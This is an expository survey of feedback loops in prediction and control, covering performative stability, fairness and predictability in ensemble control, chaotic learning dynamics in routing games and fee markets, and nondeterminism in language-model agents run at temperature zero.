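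This condition depends on the size of the feedback but not its direction, and direction matters if the learner takes small steps. Suppose a beach's operator publishes a forecast θ of the number of visitors, and people avoid crowds, so the actual number is 300 − 2θ. The stable forecast is 100. Full retraining replaces each forecast with the latest count, so a forecast of 90 leads to 120, then 60, then 180, and the error doubles each time. But if each update moves the forecast only a tenth of the way to the latest count, the error shrinks by 30% each time. In Galatolo and Lippi's terms, the direct effect is 1 and the indirect effect is 2, so J = 3.

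If people instead sought out crowds, and the number of visitors were 2θ − 100, the stable forecast would still be 100. The indirect effect would be −2 and J would be −1, so even the smallest learning steps would move the forecast away from 100. Slow learning can therefore converge when strong feedback opposes the prediction, but not when strong feedback reinforces it.

*Performative Control for Linear Dynamical Systems* (Cai, Han and Cao, 2024) extends performative stability to linear systems whose dynamics change with the controller. If the dynamics are strongly stable, a stable controller exists as long as the sum of the sensitivities is small enough. If the dynamics are unstable, the sensitivities must also decay backward in time, presumably because an unstable system amplifies early effects for longer.

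Finding a stable model can be hard even when one exists. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) cites a proof by Anagnostides and colleagues that the problem is PPAD-hard when feedback is strong. A fast general method for it would therefore also solve a large class of equilibrium problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

If the data respond to the model in jumps, there may be no stable model. In an example by Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 1 if the prediction is below one half and 0 otherwise, so retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that such jumps are common because decision-makers often act only when a prediction crosses a threshold, as when a lender approves every applicant above a certain score. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with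 Minimal Model Deployments* shows that stable random mixtures of models do exist.

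## One controller steering many users

A power company, parking operator or lender often steers many people with one signal, such as a price. It can easily check whether the total demand is right, but a customer who signs a contract cares about their own share. Fioravanti, Mareček and colleagues (2018), in *On the Ergodic Control of Ensembles*, ask when that share is predictable.

In this loop, the controller broadcasts a signal q(t) at each step t, and each user decides at random how much of the resource to take, with probabilities that depend on q(t). A filter smooths the total, for example by averaging the last two values. The controller receives only the error e(t), which is the target minus the filtered total, so it has no information about which users took the resource. The users do not communicate with each other.

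The state of this loop includes the users, the filter and the controller's memory. Suppose the loop is uniquely ergodic, meaning here that it has only one invariant distribution and every starting state leads to it. Then each user's long-run average does not depend on the starting state. Fioravanti and colleagues call this property predictability. Fairness also requires all users to have the same average.

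### A total on target, with shares that depend on the start

Many industrial controllers use *integral action*, which means they add up all past errors and base the signal on the sum. The signal keeps changing until the errors average zero, so the total ends up on target.

We can see the problem with two users and a target of one. Let y(t) be the number of users who take the resource, and let q be a discount that the controller adjusts by

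q(t+1) = q(t) + 1 − y(t).

User 1 takes the resource with probability 0.1 if q is at most 0. The probability rises linearly to 0.9 at q = ½ and stays there. User 2 responds the same way but needs a discount larger by ½, so that user's probability rises between q = ½ and q = 1.

The discount changes only by whole numbers, so if it starts at 0, it is always a whole number. At every whole number, the two users have equal probabilities. The errors average zero, so the average total is 1 and each user gets the resource half the time.

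If the discount starts at ½, it is always a whole number plus ½. At q = ½, user 1 has probability 0.9 and user 2 has probability 0.1. The discount stays at ½ with probability 0.82 per step and otherwise moves up or down by 1. At 1½, both users have probability 0.9, so the discount returns to ½ with probability 0.81. It returns from −½ with the same probability. In the long run, the discount spends 82% of the time at ½, 9% above it and 9% below it.

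| Starting discount | Average total | Share of time for user 1 | Share of time for user 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| ½ | 1 | 83% | 17% |

An operator who watches only the total cannot tell the two cases apart, because the average over the two users is 50% in both. In the second case, though, neither user's average over time is close to 50%. Neither case is chaotic, because if two runs start with slightly different discounts and the users make the same choices, the difference doesn't grow. It doesn't shrink either, so the effect of the starting discounts never fades.

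### What the theorem proves, and what the simulation shows

Fioravanti and colleagues prove that integral action has this effect whenever users choose from a finite list of consumption levels, the filter averages a finite number of past totals, and all the numbers involved are rational. The accumulated error can then move only on a grid determined by where it starts. Two runs on different grids always stay some distance apart, so the loop cannot be uniquely ergodic.

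The theorem does not quantify the difference between the shares. If the controller in our example changes the discount by only a tenth of the error, starting discounts of 0 and 0.05 still put it on different grids, but user 1's shares are close, at 85% and 84%. A sensor with continuous random noise would remove the grid and give this example a single long-run distribution.

The paper's own simulation has ten users and a target of five. The first five users' probability of taking the resource rises from 0.02 to 0.97 as the signal passes 5, while the other five users' probability falls from 0.98 to 0.03 as the signal passes 1. In 2,000 runs, a controller with integral action kept the average total at its target, but whether the first five were active after 1,000 steps depended on the controller's starting state.

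This dependence has a different cause from the grid, and it is not permanent. When the signal is above 5 or below 1, the expected total is exactly five, so the signal has no tendency to move in either direction. It typically wanders by less than 10 in 1,000 steps, so a run that starts far out on one side stays there for the whole simulation. A run on the low side will eventually wander past 1. The expected total then drops to about 0.25, and the controller quickly pushes the signal above 5, from where it almost never returns. But the average wait for this is infinite, so it would be of little help to a customer.

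Fioravanti and colleagues also tried a *lag controller*, which multiplies the old signal by 0.99 at each step before adding the new errors. The influence of the starting state then faded, but the total had a small permanent error. They admit that some of them had used integral action in such systems, including one for a fleet of hybrid cars.

### Averages over users and averages over time

Averages can disagree even more strongly when the users are identical. *On Classical Control and Smart Cities* (2018), by the same researchers, describes two users sharing one resource. Each user switches between having it and not having it with probability q = ½|e|, where e is the error. If both or neither have the resource, |e| is 1 and each switches with probability ½. After two steps on average, exactly one user has it, the error is zero, and neither user switches again.

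Before the first step, the two users are equally likely to win, so each user's average over many runs is 50%. The average over the two users is also 50%, but each user's average over time is either 0% or 100%. The controller in this example has no memory, so predictability can be lost even without integral action.

With 100 users, a target of 50 and q = |e|/100, the total also reaches 50 and stays there. In simulations with 10,000 runs for each starting number, users who started with the resource received more of it on average than those who did not.

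An average over runs can also mislead where the starting point does not matter. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) describes a game in which a coin toss multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or 0.6. The expected factor is 1.05 per round, but a typical player's money changes by a factor of √(1.5 × 0.6), or about 0.95, per round. After 100 rounds, the mean across players is 131 times the original stake, while a typical player has half a percent of it.

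Standard reinforcement learning trains a controller to maximise the expected return, an average over runs. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026) points out that a single agent's long-run reward may differ from this average. As a remedy, *Beyond expected value* (2025) proposes estimating the growth rate along single runs from the observed rewards and including it in the training objective.

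### When every start leads to the same shares

Fioravanti and colleagues prove that the loop has exactly one invariant distribution, and that every start leads to it, under four conditions:

- The controller and the filter are linear and stable, so the effect of any past input fades geometrically. The lag controller meets this condition, but integral action does not.
- The users' own dynamics are linear and stable too. For example, a water heater whose heat follows x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + b(t), where b(t) is the random amount it draws, loses a tenth of any initial difference per step. A user who chooses afresh at each step has no memory and passes automatically.
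- Every possible response has at least some fixed probability δ > 0, whatever the signal. The two users who stop switching violate this.
- The response probabilities are Dini continuous in the signal. If ω(h) is the largest change in probability that a signal change of h can cause, the integral of ω(h)/h from 0 to 1 must be finite. Any response curve with a bounded slope qualifies, but a user who reacts abruptly at a threshold does not.

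The proof treats the loop as an *iterated function system*, a process that picks one of several functions at random at each step and applies it to the state. Each function corresponds to one combination of the users' choices, and the signal affects only the probabilities of these choices. For a given combination, the next state is a fixed matrix times the current state, plus a constant, and the matrix is stable if the users, the filter and the controller are each stable.

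Two copies of the loop may start in different states. Because of the minimum probability δ, they have a chance of making the same choices for any number of steps in a row, and while they do, the distance between them shrinks geometrically. As it shrinks, their response probabilities become more similar. Dini continuity makes the remaining chances of a different choice add up to a finite number, so the copies can eventually keep making the same choices forever. The starting state then stops mattering, and a theorem by John Elton ensures that the averages along a single run converge to those of the invariant distribution.

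Two copies of a system usually converge if the average logarithm of the factor by which its functions change a distance is negative, even if some of the functions push the copies apart. Mathematicians call this condition contraction on average. The coin game meets it because its factors, 1.5 and 0.6, have an average logarithm of −0.05.

A second version of the theorem covers users with finitely many states, such as on and off. It replaces the condition on their dynamics with two requirements. Users must be able to get from every combination of states to every other, and they must not be locked into a fixed rhythm, like the robot that strays and returns on alternate steps.

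### Unique but unfair, or unique but slow

Users' shares can be perfectly predictable and still unfair. With the lag controller in the ten-user example, the signal ends up mostly above 5 from any starting point. Under the response curves, each of the first five users then gets the resource more than 90% of the time and each of the others about 3%, a roughly thirtyfold difference.

A designer can sometimes make the feedback loop converge to the fair outcome. *Long-Term Fairness in Sequential Multi-Agent Selection with Positive Reinforcement* (2024) studies institutions whose admissions influence who applies later. It gives an admission policy whose only fixed point is the target proportion of each group, and proves convergence to that point if the update step size shrinks at a suitable rate.

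Convergence can also be too slow to be useful. Fioravanti and colleagues suggest repairing the two-user example by adding a small constant β to the switching probability, so that it never reaches zero. Suppose each user switches with probability β when the total is right and still with probability ½ when it is wrong. By symmetry, each user has the resource half the time in the long run, but the user who has it keeps it for about 1/β steps.

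| Minimum probability β | Average steps until the resource changes hands | Share of time the total is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.4% |
| 0.01 | 100 | 4% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 26% |

If a step is one day, a user in the first row may wait almost three years for a turn. Raising β shortens the wait but makes the total less accurate. The theorem guarantees a unique distribution for every β above zero but doesn't give the speed of convergence, so an operator has to calculate that separately. Fioravanti and colleagues note that proving a geometric rate of convergence takes additional assumptions.

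### Nonlinear filters and power grids

Real systems are rarely linear. A virtual power plant, for example, coordinates rooftop solar panels, batteries and interruptible loads, and the losses in its power lines depend nonlinearly on the current. *Predictability and Fairness in Load Aggregation and Operations of Virtual Power Plants* (Mareček, Roubalík and colleagues, 2021) extends the theorem to controllers and filters that are incrementally input-to-state stable. This means that if two copies of a component start in different states and receive different inputs, the effect of the different starts fades, and the remaining distance between their states stays below a limit set by the largest difference between the inputs. The theorem still requires the users to contract on average.

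Kungurtsev, Marecek and colleagues (2022), in *On the Ergodic Control of Ensembles in the Presence of Non-linear Filters*, give alternative conditions, which they call relatively strong. One of them concerns the largest factor l by which any of the M functions can stretch a distance. If each function has probability at least δ, it requires

l(2 − Mδ) < 1.

Ten on/off users give 1,024 functions. If the users' probabilities can fall to 0.1, the rarest function may have a probability of one in ten billion. Mδ is then practically zero, so every function would have to at least halve all distances. A lag controller that retains 99% of its signal falls far short of this requirement.

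Kungurtsev and colleagues offer a second option that requires only that the signals of two copies end up closer together than their states were. They apply it to hybrid cars that switch between electric and combustion engines in response to pollution levels, with a filter that outputs the highest recent emissions. According to their analysis, a lag controller meets this requirement but integral action does not.

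### Equal treatment and equal impact

Zhou, Ghosh and colleagues (2022), in *Closed-Loop View of the Regulation of AI*, use the same loop to define two legal ideas. *Equal treatment* means that everyone receives the same information and the same outcome in a single pass through the loop. *Equal impact* means that each person's long-run average exists, does not depend on the initial conditions, and is the same for everyone. Unique ergodicity ensures that the averages exist and do not depend on the initial conditions, so the paper treats it as a precondition for equal impact.

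The two ideals can conflict. A lender that offers $50,000 to everyone who has never defaulted treats people equally, but people with lower incomes will default more often and lose access to credit. A limit of three times each person's salary treats people differently but may let everyone repay and build a credit history.

Zhou and colleagues simulated a lender with 1,000 households from 2002 to 2020, in five trials. They drew the households' incomes from US census data for three racial groups. Every household could get a mortgage in the first two years. After that, the lender refitted a scorecard every year to the households' incomes and past default rates. The default rates of all three groups fell to a similar level.

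This is weak evidence of equal impact. Nineteen steps cannot establish a long-run limit, and default rates can be equal even when access to mortgages is unequal. The paper's sample scorecard gives 5.77 points for an income above $15,000 and subtracts 8.17 times the household's default rate, and the lender approves scores above 0.4. A household with a lower income scores at most zero, so it never gets a mortgage and never defaults on one. A household that defaulted in both of the first two years scores −2.4 even if its income later rises. It cannot improve its record without a new loan, so under a fixed scorecard those two defaults would exclude it permanently.

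### Software for testing a loop

*humancompatible.interconnect* (Nazarov, Quinn and colleagues, 2025) presents free software for checking contraction on average. An engineer describes the controller, the users and the filter as components in PyTorch, a library for neural networks. The software then simulates the loop and estimates the average factor by which one step changes the distance between two states. If this factor stays below some constant less than 1 for every pair of states, the loop has exactly one invariant distribution.

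The test is stricter than it has to be because it averages the factors instead of their logarithms. A system with the factors 1.5 and 0.6 would fail with an average of 1.05, even though the average of their logarithms is negative. Passing the test in simulation does not prove that the system would always pass, since the simulated states may not include the worst pair.

One example has a controller with integral action and two groups of users. Integral action causes the grid problem when the signal affects only the probabilities of choices from a finite list. In this example, each user's consumption is a function of the signal itself, so the example does not contradict the earlier theorem. If consumption rises steadily with the signal, a run with a higher signal accumulates lower errors, and the difference between two runs shrinks.

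In another example, the controller is a neural network and the users form two groups of 20 that respond differently. A third models a ride-hailing market in which one AI system sets incentives for drivers and another for passengers. Nazarov and colleagues name scale as the main limitation. Methods with a known error bound can handle networks with widths and depths in the hundreds, while methods that work for networks of any size have no such bound.

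### Controllers that learn

A neural network without memory can still satisfy the theorem's conditions. We can treat it as part of the users' response: the network takes the filtered total as input, and the users' probabilities depend on its output. If that output changes smoothly enough and every response keeps its minimum probability, the same proof applies.

A recurrent network, which carries information from step to step, is riskier. If its reward depends only on how close the total is to the target, training may give it a memory close to integral action, because a fading memory leaves an error. In the ten-user example, the lag controller leaves the total about 0.1 below the target of five. Retaining 99.99% of the signal at each step instead of 99% would cut this error to less than 0.01, but the influence of the starting signal would take roughly 10,000 steps to fade instead of 100.

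Retraining adds the network's parameters and training data to the state of the loop, so they would also have to contract on average. They may not, because a learner that retrains on data it has influenced can have several equilibria. Zhou and colleagues' lender also averages each household's record over all past years. If a household has a loan every year, its first year still makes up a nineteenth of the final average, but the theorem assumes that the influence of old inputs fades geometrically.

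*Simulating Eutopia* (2026) points out that most research on long-term fairness avoids this problem by assuming that the population changes according to rules the decision-maker cannot affect. A lender could at least prevent permanent exclusion by approving a small random share of the applicants it would otherwise reject. This would restore a minimum probability like β in the two-user example, but more borrowers would default.

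## Several learners choosing between two roads

The power customers and parking users responded to a signal at random, but they never changed how they responded. If users learn, each one's experience depends on what the others have learned. In *The route to chaos in routing games*, Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues (2019) study a simple case in which a large population of drivers chooses between two roads every day, and every driver learns from the previous day's delays.

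### How the drivers learn

The delay on each road is proportional to the number of drivers on it. Let x be the share of drivers on road 1, and suppose that the delay is 30x minutes on road 1 and 70(1 − x) minutes on road 2. At x = 0.7 both roads take 21 minutes, so nobody gains by switching. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium. It is also the best split for the population as a whole, because the average driver's delay is

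30x² + 70(1 − x)² = 21 + 100(x − 0.7)².

The drivers use a standard learning algorithm called multiplicative weights update. Each driver gives both roads a weight and chooses between them with probabilities proportional to the weights. At the end of the day, the driver multiplies each road's weight by 1 − ε for every minute of delay on it, where ε is the learning rate. With ε = 0.15, each extra minute costs a road 15% of its weight. If all drivers start with the same weights and learn at the same rate, the share on road 1 follows

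x(n+1) = x(n)/(x(n) + (1 − x(n))·exp(a(x(n) − b))).

Here b is the equilibrium share, 0.7 in the example, and a measures how strongly the population reacts. In the example, a = 100·ln(1/(1 − ε)), where 100 is the sum of the two delay coefficients, 30 and 70. Doubling the number of drivers would double both coefficients and therefore a, so heavier traffic has the same effect on x as faster learning.

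### From a steady split to chaos

Near the equilibrium, a small deviation changes by a factor of 1 − ab(1 − b) each day. It dies out as long as a is below 2/(b(1 − b)), which is 9.5 in the example and corresponds to a learning rate of 9%. Above this threshold, the drivers overreact, and when road 1 is too crowded, so many of them leave it that road 2 exceeds its equilibrium load by even more the next day.

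The table shows what happens in simulations of the example as a rises.

| a | Share on road 1 | Average share | Average driver's delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 9.5 | settles at 0.70 | 0.70 | 21 minutes |
| 11 | alternates between 0.90 and 0.50 | 0.70 | 25 minutes |
| 16 | varies irregularly | 0.70 | 28 minutes |
| 20 | repeats 0.13, 1.00, 0.97 | 0.70 | 37 minutes |

The two-day cycle becomes a four-day cycle at about a = 12.9, followed by cycles of eight days, sixteen days and so on. Chotibut and colleagues varied b instead and found that the gaps between successive doublings shrink by a factor of 4.669, as they do in the logistic map. At a = 16, the Lyapunov exponent over the first 50 days is about 0.3 per day. If we know today's share to within 0.001 and can tolerate an error of 0.1, the prediction horizon is about 15 days.

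Two identical roads (b = 0.5) never produce chaos. Chotibut and colleagues prove that the split of traffic between them settles if a is at most 8 and otherwise alternates between two values from almost every starting point. At a = 16, those values are 2% and 98%. The traffic is then predictable, but the average delay is 92% above the optimum.

### Why the average split is always right

The average share is 0.7 in every row of the table, and this is not a coincidence. Let L = ln(x/(1 − x)) be the log-odds of road 1. The learning rule multiplies the odds x/(1 − x) by exp(−a(x − b)), so

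L(n+1) = L(n) − a(x(n) − b).

Adding up T days of this and dividing by aT gives

average of x − b = (L(0) − L(T))/(aT).

If L stays bounded, the right-hand side goes to zero as T grows, so the average share must approach b.

L stays bounded because it falls whenever x is above b and rises whenever x is below b. It can therefore overshoot its equilibrium value by no more than one day's jump, which is at most ab upwards and a(1 − b) downwards. These limits add up to a, so once L is within this range, L(0) − L(T) is at most a in size. The average share over T days is then within 1/T of b. After 100 days, the average is within one percentage point of b, even though nobody could have predicted the split on day 50. The average of independent random draws would converge more slowly, with an error proportional to 1/√T.

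The argument does not use the distribution of x. That distribution can change abruptly with a, as when the irregular path gives way to a three-day cycle, but the average share does not depend on a and follows b exactly. The derivative that linear response requires therefore exists everywhere for this average, even if it does not exist for others.

With more than two roads, each road's average share also converges to its equilibrium value. If delays are proportional to a power of the load instead of the load itself, only a weaker result holds, namely that both roads have the same average delay.

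### Why the average delay is too long

The average delay depends on the square of x − b, so days above the equilibrium do not offset days below it. These are the first ten days at a = 16, starting from an even split.

| Day | Share on road 1 | Delay on road 1 | Delay on road 2 | Average driver's delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 15.0 | 35.0 | 25.0 |
| 1 | 0.961 | 28.8 | 2.7 | 27.8 |
| 2 | 0.274 | 8.2 | 50.8 | 39.1 |
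| 3 | 0.997 | 29.9 | 0.2 | 29.8 |
| 4 | 0.748 | 22.4 | 17.7 | 21.2 |
| 5 | 0.580 | 17.4 | 29.4 | 22.4 |
| 6 | 0.904 | 27.1 | 6.8 | 25.1 |
| 7 | 0.265 | 8.0 | 51.4 | 39.9 |
| 8 | 0.997 | 29.9 | 0.2 | 29.8 |
| 9 | 0.765 | 23.0 | 16.4 | 21.4 |
| Average | 0.699 | 21.0 | 21.1 | 28.2 |

Each road takes 21 minutes on average, but the average driver needs 28 because most drivers use a road on the days when it is slow. On day 3, for example, road 2 takes 12 seconds, but almost nobody uses it.

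A driver who always took the same road would average 21 minutes and save seven a day. Learning theorists call this difference regret. Drivers cannot tell from the delays which road is better, because on average neither is. Chotibut and colleagues suggest that this is why the chaos sustains itself.

In general, with linear delays,

average cost / equilibrium cost = 1 + Var(x)/(b(1 − b)),

where Var(x) is the long-run average of (x − b)². Since x lies between 0 and 1 and averages b, its variance is at most b(1 − b), so the average cost can at most double. It comes close to doubling when nearly everybody takes the same road every day. With steeper delays, the loss can be much larger. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (2026) gives a formula for two identical roads whose delays grow as the p-th power of the load. If nearly everyone takes the same road each day, the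 cost is close to 2ᵖ times the optimum, or 16 times for p = 4.

The average travel time also responds less smoothly to a than the average share does. In the example, it stays at 21 minutes until a reaches the threshold of 9.5, then starts rising at 3.8 minutes per unit of a, so it has no derivative at the threshold.

### What the proof of chaos covers

Chotibut and colleagues prove that if the roads differ, sufficiently heavy traffic always leads to Li–Yorke chaos. In such chaos, there is an uncountable set of starting points from which any two trajectories come arbitrarily close together and move apart again, infinitely often. A three-day cycle is enough to prove this kind of chaos.

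Li–Yorke chaos does not imply a positive Lyapunov exponent on typical paths, because a random start may have zero probability of landing on one of the chaotic starting points. At a = 20 the example is Li–Yorke chaotic, but almost every start leads to the three-day cycle, where the exponent is −0.2 per day and the traffic stays predictable indefinitely.

*Natural Invariant Measures for Chaotic Game Dynamics* (Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues, 2026) shows that this is common. If b is a fraction k/n in lowest terms and a is large enough, almost every start leads to a cycle of n days. For b = 7/10, very heavy traffic therefore ends in a ten-day cycle. The claim that rising demand makes traffic unpredictable is too strong for such values of b, although it may hold for intermediate demand.

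There may also be more than one long-run distribution. At a = 26 and b = 0.3868, Bielawski and colleagues found a four-day cycle and a six-day cycle, and the starting split determines which one the traffic settles into. Chotibut and colleagues found a similar pair at b = 0.61 whose average costs differ. The average share is the same in both cycles, so a planner who measured only that share would not notice the difference.

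### Drivers who differ

Real drivers differ in their starting beliefs and in how fast they learn. Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2025), in *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games*, divide the population into types, each with its own starting probabilities and learning strength aᵢ. If X is the share of the whole population on road 1, type i's log-odds of choosing that road change by −aᵢ(X − b) each day. The same summation then shows that X averages b.

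This does not hold for individual drivers. The log-odds add up past errors, so the drivers together behave like a controller with integral action, and each driver's share can depend on the starting probabilities. Suppose half the drivers start with a probability of 0.9 of taking road 1 and the other half with 0.5. The total share on road 1 is then 0.7, both roads take 21 minutes, and no driver's probability ever changes. When the total fluctuates, a single driver's average may not converge.

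We can work out when a mixed population is stable from the same rule. If xᵢ is the probability with which type i takes road 1 at equilibrium, small deviations die out as long as the population average of aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ) is below 2. Two consequences follow for the example:

- Different beliefs help. With the probabilities 0.9 and 0.5, the average of xᵢ(1 − xᵢ) is 0.17 instead of 0.21, so the threshold for a rises from 9.5 to 11.8.
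- Drivers who stop learning help the others. At a = 16, the equilibrium becomes stable if just over 40% of the drivers keep their probability fixed at 0.7.

Neither removes the instability permanently. Bielawski and colleagues prove that fast enough learning still leads to Li–Yorke chaos when one road is slower than the other under the same traffic. In their simulations, chaotic traffic was sometimes more efficient than a regular cycle. The same is true in the example, where travel takes nine minutes longer in the three-day cycle than in the chaos at a = 16.

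This model is close to the El Farol bar problem, in which people want to go to a bar only if fewer than, say, 60% of the population go. In early computer experiments with many forecasting rules, attendance never settled but averaged 60%. The summation argument explains this for learners who use multiplicative weights.

### Slower learning, forgetting and noise

One remedy is to reduce the learning rate over time, for example to 1/√n on day n, which eventually makes regret vanish. Chotibut and colleagues reply that this may take hundreds of years in a large city, because the guarantee weakens as the worst possible traffic jam gets larger. In the example, the learning rate would fall below the threshold after about four months, or 30 years with ten times as much traffic. They also show that traffic would stay chaotic forever if the population grew in proportion to √n, but this would require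 a hundredfold increase by day 10,000.

*Unpredictable Dynamics in Congestion Games* (Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues, 2022) shows that forgetting can also prevent chaos. In the extreme case, drivers remember only the previous day, and the rule becomes L(n+1) = −a(x(n) − b). A larger share today then always means a smaller share tomorrow and a larger one the day after. The shares on every second day can therefore only move in one direction, so the traffic either settles or alternates between two values.

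However, predictable traffic can be slower than chaotic traffic. At a = 16, the share of forgetful drivers on road 1 alternates between 1% and nearly 100%, and their average delay is 49 minutes, compared with 28 minutes under chaos. The average share on road 1 also drops to 50%, because the log-odds no longer add up all past errors.

Unbiased noise changes the average share very little. Suppose shared random errors, for instance in a traffic report, add a disturbance with mean zero and standard deviation 0.5 to the log-odds each day. At a = 16, the disturbances typically shift the average share over 100 days by 0.5/(16 × √100), or about 0.003. A constant error does not average out, so if every driver believes that road 1 is two minutes faster than it is, the average share moves to 0.72. As on the logistic map, Gaussian noise also leaves only one long-run distribution, although weak noise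 may take a very long time to move the traffic from one cycle to another.

### Chaos in other games

The two-road game becomes chaotic only because the drivers react in daily steps. If they adjusted continuously, x would move to b without overshooting. *On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics* (Falniowski and Mertikopoulos, 2025) compares three step-by-step learning rules that all become the continuous replicator dynamics as the steps shrink. The three rules can behave very differently even in games with two players and two strategies.

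In some games, learning is chaotic even in continuous time. *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game* (Sato, Akiyama and Farmer, 2002) showed this for two players learning rock-paper-scissors. When one player's gain is exactly the other's loss, each still earns the equilibrium payoff on average despite the chaos. Bielawski and colleagues consider chaos on the roads more worrying, because drivers all want to avoid congestion but fail to coordinate.

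Chaos may be typical of complicated games. Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, studied two-player games with many possible moves and found that strategies do not converge over a large range of learning parameters. The attractors can have so many dimensions that play looks random. Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, found that the range of parameters with a stable outcome shrinks to nothing as the number of players grows.

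Both studies draw the payoffs at random, so their results describe typical games with random payoffs, which real markets may not resemble. The kind of game also matters. An earlier version of the study reports cycles and chaos in competitive games, but many different resting points in cooperative ones. Drivers share an interest in avoiding congestion, but this does not protect them from cycles and chaos in the same way when they learn in large steps.

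Prediction models can also destabilise one another. Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, extend performative prediction to several models predicting the same outcome. They prove that the models can converge to the best outcome under suitable conditions, but can become chaotic if they learn too fast.

What counts as too fast can depend on the number of models. Take the beach whose visitors avoid crowds, and suppose that n apps publish the same forecast, each of them keeping two people away per forecast visitor. If every app moves its forecast a tenth of the way to the latest count, each update multiplies the error by 1 − 0.1(1 + 2n). For one app the factor is 0.7 and the forecast converges. For ten apps it is −1.1 and the error grows, although no app has changed its learning rate. (This linear example diverges. Chaos would also require something that keeps the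 forecasts bounded.)

### Fees, bids and prices

The rule in use that most resembles the two-road rule sets transaction fees on Ethereum, a blockchain. After every block of transactions, the protocol raises the base fee if the block was fuller than a target and lowers it if emptier. Leonardos, Monnot and colleagues (2021) prove in *Dynamical Analysis of the EIP-1559 Ethereum Fee Market* that the fee converges if the adjustment steps are small enough, and that larger steps can cause Li–Yorke chaos.

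The summation argument also applies to this rule. In the version Ethereum adopted in 2021, the fee changes by at most an eighth per block. A full block, which is twice the target size, adds ln(1.125) = 0.118 to the logarithm of the fee, and an empty block subtracts 0.134. As long as the fee stays bounded, these changes must average to zero in the long run. At most 53% of blocks can then be full if the rest are empty, so the average block is at most about 6% above the target size, however chaotic the fee is. The argument does not show how much the fee fluctuates or what users pay on average.

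In online advertising, programs called autobidders bid on behalf of advertisers, subject to a minimum return on spending. *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions* (2026) proves that the interaction between autobidders can be chaotic even without budget limits, in both discrete and continuous time. When it is, a rounding error in a simulation soon ruins a long-term forecast. The proof is about a model of these auctions and does not establish how often real ones are chaotic.

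The evidence that learners fail to settle is somewhat more concrete for wireless networks. Chotibut and colleagues cite simulations by Appavoo, Gilbert and Tan in which 20 devices chose among three networks. Multiplicative weights and a variant for devices that observe only their own network both failed to reach equilibrium and did worse than simple greedy rules. Appavoo, Gilbert and Tan attributed this to slow stabilisation, which is different from chaos.

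Pricing and trading programs may satisfy fewer of the model's assumptions. The drivers in the model all see the same delays, react at the same moment and use a rule that adds up past errors. Programs that update at different times would spread out their reactions, which should reduce the overshooting. Programs from the same supplier that respond to the same price would behave more like the drivers. A program that learns by another method, such as Q-learning, need not keep any average on target. Chaos and noise are hard to tell apart in recorded prices, so a more direct test would be to slow all the programs' learning in a trial and see whether the fluctuations stop once the learning rate falls below a threshold.

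## Language-model agents that read the results of their own actions

A language model is a neural network that takes a text as input and computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. A program picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The model becomes an agent when the program lets it call tools, such as a search engine or a command line. Unlike the drivers on the two roads, the model usually doesn't learn during a run, so its parameters stay fixed.

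Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, write the loop in steps. At step k the model reads the context C(k), which contains everything so far, and writes a response G(k). If the response calls a tool, the environment returns a result R(k). The next context is

C(k+1) = C(k) ⊕ G(k) ⊕ R(k),

where ⊕ joins texts end to end. The state of this closed loop is the context together with the environment, for example the files on the computer where the agent works.

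### Sampling, rounding and a changing environment

Most programs choose the next token at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much the choice varies. At temperature T, the probability of a token is proportional to its original probability raised to the power 1/T. If two tokens have probabilities of 60% and 40% at T = 1, they have 69% and 31% at T = 0.5. At T = 0 the program always takes the most likely token, which engineers call greedy decoding. Sampling acts as action noise, which greedy decoding should remove.

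The environment adds process noise. A website may change between two runs, or a tool may respond too late. Experimenters can avoid this by using simulated tools that always return the same result for the same input.

Rounding is a less obvious source of variation. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0 in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, attribute the varying order to the scheduling of parallel threads on the chip. The AI company Thinking Machines disagrees in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), arguing that the usual calculations in a language model run in a fixed order as long as the batch of users' requests being processed together is the same.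 But the server splits up the sums differently when the batch size changes, and the batch size depends on how busy the server is, which no single user can see.

A rounding error changes the text only if the two most probable tokens are nearly tied. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. Another run on the same question gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. Greedy decoding therefore chose "know" in the first run and "have" in the second, and the model generated the rest of each answer based on that choice.

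### Repeating a run at temperature zero

Thinking Machines gave the language model Qwen3-235B the same request for information about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different answers, the most common of which occurred only 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and eight with "New York City".

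The company then replaced the calculations with batch-invariant versions, which add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds with the new versions, up from 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that the same fix worked in other software, reducing the number of different outputs in 50 trials from as many as 18 to one.

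Even with batch invariance, results can differ between types of hardware. Yuan and colleagues ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size, in each of three number formats. The table shows how much results varied on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition problems, for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that writes long chains of reasoning.

| Format | Bits for the digits | Standard deviation of accuracy | Average standard deviation of answer length |
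|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 7 | 9.15 points | 9,190 tokens |
| FP16 | 10 | 5.74 points | 5,990 tokens |
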